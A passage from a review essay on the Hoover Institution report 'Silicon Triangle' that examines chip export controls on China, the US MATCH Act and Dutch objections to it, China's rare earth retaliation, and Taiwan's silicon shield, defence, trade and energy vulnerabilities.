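China already owns many of these machines, but Pottinger and the editors argue that scale matters. They accept that China will make 28nm chips and want to stop it from making enough of them, cheaply enough, to flood the world market. That argument was reasonable in early 2023, but China then sharply increased its purchases. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024. A House of Representatives committee found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers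 in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

A ban on selling China new machines would now achieve less, and maintenance has become more important. Wong and Plummer cite ASML's suggestion that 90 percent of the equipment it has ever sold is still in use. China's machines could therefore run for decades, but they need spare parts, software and expert repairs.

Western companies would also lose revenue. *Silicon Triangle* responds that the toolmakers were profitable before the Chinese boom and that fabs elsewhere were waiting years for DUV machines. It adds that the Netherlands could impose a "soft ban" by moving Chinese buyers to the back of the queue. But ASML's executives said in 2023 that they could fill so many Chinese orders because other customers had postponed theirs, so the queue was less dependable than the report assumed. Demand has since recovered, and ASML took a record €13.2 billion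 of orders in the last quarter of 2025, but more than half of that was for EUV machines, which do not replace lost DUV sales.

ITIF (2025) modelled what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market entirely, and warned of lower research spending and fewer jobs. That is a worst case for chip sales and shows little about a ban on one kind of machine. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Export Control* sets out a more relevant principle, that governments should not control most products if buyers can get them from another country. Controls on immersion DUV machines fit this principle better than controls on most equipment, because only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell the machines in any number, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would both have to take part.

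The editors respond least well to the objection that the motive for the controls is commercial. They admit that the group had no unanimous view, and write that "what is economic today could become security tomorrow". That reasoning could justify controls on almost any industry. The Dutch government would also find it hard to use, because it has to defend its licensing decisions on security grounds.

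A better reason for controls is that a rule based on what the buyer promises to make is hard to enforce if the same lithography machine can print 28nm chips in one pass and 7nm chips in several. Pottinger and the editors argue mainly from dumping and dependence, and so make less of this point than they could. The enforcement problem would justify controls on immersion machines, but not on every tool used for 28nm chips.

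### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill now in Congress, comes close to the 28nm proposal. It would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access to DUV Equipment* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their own controls. After that, the United States would restrict their companies' equipment.

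The US MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government objects to the economic damage and loss of sovereignty. The government also considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

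On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the European Union. Ma (2026) relays these statements from Reuters and Bloomberg in the *Global Times* article *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

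Pottinger wanted the European Union to prove its seriousness by joining controls on China, but the Dutch are instead seeking its help against an American control. The bill's sponsors have adopted his goal but not the COCOM method, which let each country choose how to carry out a shared decision. Their impatience is understandable after three years of heavy Chinese buying, but the United States would be coercing the Netherlands, the country whose voluntary cooperation matters most for lithography.

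### How far China has got

China has advanced further than the 2023 book might suggest, though at high cost. According to an analysis in the journal American Affairs of the controls after October 2023, leading Chinese firms still had access to immersion DUV machines for work below 28nm. Under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs, SMIC has pushed ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields, according to a 2026 article in the same journal. By late 2025, SMIC was making a phone processor that analysts placed near the 5nm generation, while TSMC was starting volume production at 2nm.

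Chinese engineers are also developing lithography machines. SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine in 2025. Reuters reported that December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028.

This fits Pottinger's modest claim that controls cause delay, but it doesn't settle whether they also speed up China's efforts to replace foreign tools. The editors respond that Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency long before the controls and that reassurance has rarely worked. They are probably right about the government, but many Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines until they could no longer count on getting them.

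### Selling AI chips to China

The working group was willing to let China buy ordinary chips, but the editors write that the "sale of advanced chips should be prohibited". American policy has moved away from this. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes how the Biden administration kept tightening its controls, ending with a rule that would have restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded that rule. In January 2026 it began considering licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor though not the company's best. The government takes a 25 percent share through the chip tariff described in the previous section.

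Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for American research. Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. The ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, takes no side and argues that the best policy depends on American goals and on forecasts of AI and Chinese technology. The editors' position follows from Sullivan's view, which Pottinger quotes, that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible", but it is harder to reconcile with their concern for the revenue that pays for research.

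A ban on sales would also leave a gap, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The United States may therefore license the sale of an H200 to a company in China while restricting that company's access to chips in Malaysia. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since the chips in Malaysia may be more powerful, but it is much more complicated than the editors' ban.

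### China's own export controls

In their chapter on Chinese competition, Daly and Turpin describe China's export control law as an "empty regulatory shell". This was fair when they wrote it, because Beijing had made little use of the 2020 law. It was out of date by the report's launch, because China had announced two weeks earlier that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips.

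| Date | American or allied action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | The Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking equipment. | China requires export licences for gallium and germanium. |
| December 2024 | BIS lists 140 more organisations and restricts advanced memory chips. | A day later, China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. |
| April 2025 | President Trump raises tariffs sharply. | China requires licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. |
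| September–October 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates. | China claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths. |

The April 2025 licences had the most visible effect. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and within weeks Ford had to halt production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets. The October rules copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. They would have applied to some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and uses in chips at 14nm and below would have required individual review. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that much of the technology rivalry takes place through such laws, as each power expands its regulations and gives itself new legal authority.

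Under a truce, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule, a control that the working group had recommended. *Export Control Loopholes*, the Foundation for American Innovation's testimony to Congress, treats China's rare earth controls as a warning of what China could do if it also dominated mature chips. That strengthens the case for the 28nm proposal, but the rare earth controls also show that China could retaliate in painful ways long before the proposal had any effect.

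Magistad's chapter recommends that the United States and its partners secure supplies of critical minerals, but neither design for an allied control body includes a shared mineral reserve or a promise to help any member that China punishes. The Netherlands and Japan would have good reason to ask for both before agreeing to tighter controls.

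## Proposals on Taiwan and the risk of war

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry protects the island from attack. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, has called it a holy mountain range protecting the country, and the journalist Craig Addison called it a "silicon shield" in 2000. In one version, China holds back because a war would cut off its own chip supply. In the other, the United States and its allies would have to defend Taiwan to protect theirs.

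Both versions have some basis in fact, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In the Hoover Institution volume, Templeman and Mastro report that more than 90 percent of the chips used in China were imported or came from foreign companies. But Schell and colleagues write that the working group's members "did not generally accept" that the industry gives Taiwan a meaningful shield.

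### What Beijing would gain from the fabs

The group thought China's leaders would base any decision to go to war on much more than chips. Xi Jinping calls unification a historical task, and a government prepared to fight the United States for it would probably accept a chip shortage too.

Some analysts worry instead that the fabs make Taiwan more tempting to seize. Defense Priorities, a Washington research centre that favours a restrained foreign policy, cites a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China must take TSMC if the West imposes sanctions like those on Russia.

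Templeman and Mastro explain why this would probably fail. A fab's machines need constant maintenance by the companies that made them, most of which are American, Japanese or European. Pottinger adds that a fab needs daily supplies of materials and software upgrades from abroad. TSMC's senior engineers, many of them trained in the United States, might leave. Customers such as Apple would have to trust a company under Beijing's control with their designs. Defense Priorities reaches the same conclusion and calls the captured fabs a hollow prize.

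That deals with what China would gain, but not with what its rivals would lose. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the United States would lose most of its leading-edge supply, while the loss to China shrinks each year as its own chipmakers improve. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative power might accept that trade. "Silicon Triangle" mentions the possibility of denying the fabs to the West but never adequately addresses it.

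### Moving production out of Taiwan

In the Hoover Institution conclusion, the editors say that attracting Taiwanese chipmakers to the United States does not weaken the shield. If chips barely affect Beijing's decision, it can't matter much where TSMC makes them. The editors also think closer business and research ties would strengthen deterrence.

This answers only the first version of the shield argument. Even if Beijing doesn't care about the chips themselves, it cares a great deal about whether the United States would fight. If Chinese planners think Americans would fight for chips, moving chip production elsewhere could make an attack look safer. The report's argument therefore depends on Beijing believing that Washington would defend Taiwan for other reasons.

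Many Taiwanese doubt that it would. Templeman and Mastro acknowledge that public opinion is "primed to resist" moving the most advanced production abroad. When TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of paying Donald Trump a protection fee. Taiwan's government tries to keep TSMC's overseas fabs a generation or two behind those at home. This preserves some of the shield but limits how much security the United States gets from the Arizona fabs.

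Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, made these fears worse in September 2025. He proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need, and argued that Washington would then be better able to defend the island. Ford similarly says that a president should be free to decide without worrying about chips. But Lutnick presented his proposal as a bargain, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan would not agree to it.

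TSMC's investment has continued to grow anyway. In December, Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* that the company would invest another $100 billion. That would raise the total from $265 billion to $365 billion, unless it is the July pledge announced again.

### The intervention test

The editors write that the United States should decide whether to fight for Taiwan based on common values and regional security, not chip supply. They would therefore consider their domestic proposals successful if access to Taiwan's chips were no longer a significant factor in the decision.

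The reasoning is better for Taiwan than it first sounds. A country that would fight only for chips would lose interest once it could make enough of its own, but an interest in Taiwan's democracy would remain. Still, making enough chips at home would remove one reason to help Taiwan, and nobody can prove in advance that the remaining reasons are enough. I expect a nervous government in Taipei to pay more attention to the lost reason than to the ones that remain.

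The editors try to make up for this by pairing the diversification of chip production with "a strong operational commitment" to help defend Taiwan. But under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States doesn't say in advance whether it would fight. Templeman and Mastro don't ask Washington to abandon this policy formally, but they want it to show its commitment through actions such as trade deals and defence cooperation. These proposals therefore serve partly to compensate Taiwan for the chip production it is giving up.

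The test is also hard to apply, because a president's motives become visible only in a crisis, if then. The limited evidence suggests that the United States is failing it. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in June 2026 that chips and related parts made up about 70 percent of American imports from Taiwan, after rapid growth driven by AI. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said the same month that Taiwan's role in AI supply chains was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

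Taiwan's government now uses this dependence as an argument. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington make a similar business case for stability to Americans and to Beijing. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the same dependence could trap the United States. The report's editors wanted Americans to stop thinking about Taiwan in transactional terms, but the AI boom has made this much harder.

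### Pottinger's case for keeping China dependent

Pottinger doubts that the silicon shield deters Beijing today, but he wants to use chips to make war look more damaging to China. He describes an attack on Taiwan as an act of optimism, because Xi would have to believe that war would achieve more than peaceful means and that China could manage the consequences. If China still needed foreign chips, the prospect of a supply shock after an attack might weaken the second belief.

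This argument is compatible with moving fabs to Arizona, because the threat comes from an allied embargo, not from where the factories are. The argument is also modest, since Pottinger accepts that chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in Beijing's decision.

The obvious objection is that a country already cut off has less to lose. Pottinger has a good answer for ordinary chips, which he would keep selling to China so that it still had a supply to lose. The objection is much stronger for advanced chips, whose sale to China the editors want to ban outright, because Beijing can't be deterred by the threat of losing processors it already can't buy.

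Chipmaking machines fall somewhere in between. Once the allies ban new machines in peacetime, they can no longer threaten to do so, but the machines already in China still need foreign parts and repairs. The 28nm proposal would withdraw the skilled labour that keeps some of them running. If deterrence is the main aim, it would make more sense to continue the repairs and threaten to stop them. The editors come close to this when they describe their China proposals as points on a sliding scale that the allies could adjust to Beijing's behaviour.

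Defense Priorities argues that more American efforts at deterrence could lead Beijing to attack sooner by convincing it that its chances are getting worse. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when an American oil embargo forced them to choose between retreating and fighting before their reserves ran out. Chip controls are much less severe than that embargo, and China's growing military strength may give it reasons to wait. But Pottinger doesn't consider in his chapter whether deterrence could hasten an attack.

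Estimates of the total cost of a conflict suggest that his policy would add fairly little. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics modelled the first-year loss of output from a war that drew in the United States, and from a blockade without one:

| Loss of GDP | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Blockade | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 5% |

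The world's loss in the war scenario is about $10 trillion. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or wider financial effects. Both estimates predate much of the spending on AI data centres, so they may now be too low. A leader willing to lose a sixth of China's output is unlikely to change his mind over a somewhat worse chip shortage. The policy might matter more if he expected a short blockade with small losses.

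### Weapons and crisis exercises

The editors say military planning is beyond the scope of their study, but they strongly endorse a "porcupine" strategy. Under this strategy, Taiwan would buy large numbers of small, mobile weapons that are hard to destroy, such as missiles and drones, instead of relying on a few expensive ships and aircraft. The editors also want more joint training between Taiwan, the United States and other countries in the region.

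American factories were already years behind on Taiwan's weapons orders in 2023. As a solution, "Silicon Triangle" proposes coproduction, in which Taiwanese companies would make American-designed weapons on the island. Templeman and Mastro propose a joint industry task force to find suitable weapons and work through the American rules on sharing military technology. They argue that Taiwan's politicians would find it easier to support higher defence spending if some of the money stayed in Taiwan. Local factories would be within range of Chinese missiles, so the weapons would need to be ready before a war.

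Arms deliveries to Taiwan remained slow after the book appeared. Taiwan ordered 66 F-16 fighters in 2019, but Lockheed Martin did not deliver the first until March 2025. That December the Trump administration approved arms sales worth about $11 billion, a record for Taiwan, while more than $20 billion of earlier orders were still outstanding. The package included rocket launchers, drones and anti-tank missiles, which fit the porcupine strategy.

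Coproduction is at an early stage. In September 2025 Taiwan's military research institute displayed the Barracuda-500, a cheap cruise missile it plans to build with the American company Anduril. Two months later Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed an extra $40 billion of defence spending, but the opposition parties, which control the legislature, repeatedly delayed it. Feith's warning about underinvestment in this kind of defence suggests that American delay isn't the only problem.

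The book also proposes exercises in which companies and officials from both countries would rehearse a sudden loss of chips from an earthquake or a blockade, and plan the recovery. Taiwan's semiconductor research institute would work with the National Semiconductor Technology Center in the United States. The idea is inexpensive and sensible, but it has had no obvious American partner since the Commerce Department decided to cancel its deal with the centre's operator.

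### Trade and tax

Taiwan had sought a free-trade agreement with the United States for more than a decade. Templeman and Mastro argue that an agreement would deter China by showing American commitment. They ask why President Biden had offered at least four times to defend the island but had not first offered it a trade deal.

The agreement that Taiwan eventually got falls far short of the sign of commitment the working group had in mind. By July 2026 the two sides had signed a reciprocal trade agreement and an investment memorandum, according to CNA. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce most of its tariffs on American goods, and its companies promised $250 billion of investment, but the United States did not remove its own tariffs in return. That month it was about to impose a 10 percent tariff on certain Taiwanese products. Cheng said this rate was not final, because it depended on an investigation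 into alleged excess capacity in Taiwan's factories, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

Taiwan is also only partly included in Pax Silica, an American initiative for secure chip supply chains. The initiative had 25 signatories by November 2026, including Japan and the European Union. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department lists Taiwan only as a "Non-Signatory Participant".

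Double taxation raises the cost of sending Taiwanese engineers to Arizona and of bringing profits home, because without a tax agreement both governments can tax the same income. An ordinary treaty is difficult because the United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Congress has tried to avoid this problem with a bill that would change American tax law instead. If Taiwan offered matching relief, the bill would cut the usual 30 percent tax on dividends, interest and royalties paid to Taiwanese investors to 10 or 15 percent.

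The House of Representatives passed the bill by 423 votes to 1 in January 2025, but the Senate has not passed it. In July 2026 the Hong Kong China News Agency reported that, according to Taiwan's foreign ministry, the bill was stuck in the Senate Finance Committee because of opposition to all tax bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Senate Passage of U.S.–Taiwan Double Tax Relief This Year* (2026) describes a renewed appeal by business groups on 17 November. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again. Taiwan's companies have meanwhile promised hundreds of billions of dollars of investment without the tax relief that was supposed to make it easier.

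### Electricity under blockade

Fabs need a constant supply of electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Using 2023 figures, the editors put the island's reserves at about forty days of coal and roughly ten days of natural gas, and TSMC's share of its power use at 5 percent. Templeman and Mastro put TSMC's share at nearly 10 percent in 2022, a difference the book doesn't explain. They also say the government required only eight days of gas reserves.

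These numbers matter more for chip supply than almost anything else in the book, but the editors' response to them is weak. They recommend that the US Department of Energy and its laboratories share statistics and technical expertise with Taiwan, and suggest that California do the same. That might help Taiwan plan, but it wouldn't add to its fuel reserves. Templeman and Mastro more usefully call for larger reserves and a stronger grid, and suggest that Taiwan may have to reconsider closing its nuclear plants, whose reactors can run for well over a year on one load of fuel.

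Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, nearly three-quarters of voters supported restarting the plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The economics ministry concluded in November that a restart was feasible, although the safety checks alone were expected to take at least a year and a half. The government has raised the minimum gas reserve to 11 days and plans to reach 14 in 2027. But gas now produces nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, so the island has become more dependent on the fuel that would run out first.

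In war games that CSIS published in July 2025, a blockaded Taiwan ran out of natural gas after about ten days and coal after seven weeks. The fabs are among the largest users of electricity, and a government rationing it would probably cut off factories before hospitals. China could therefore stop much of the world's supply of advanced chips without damaging the fabs.
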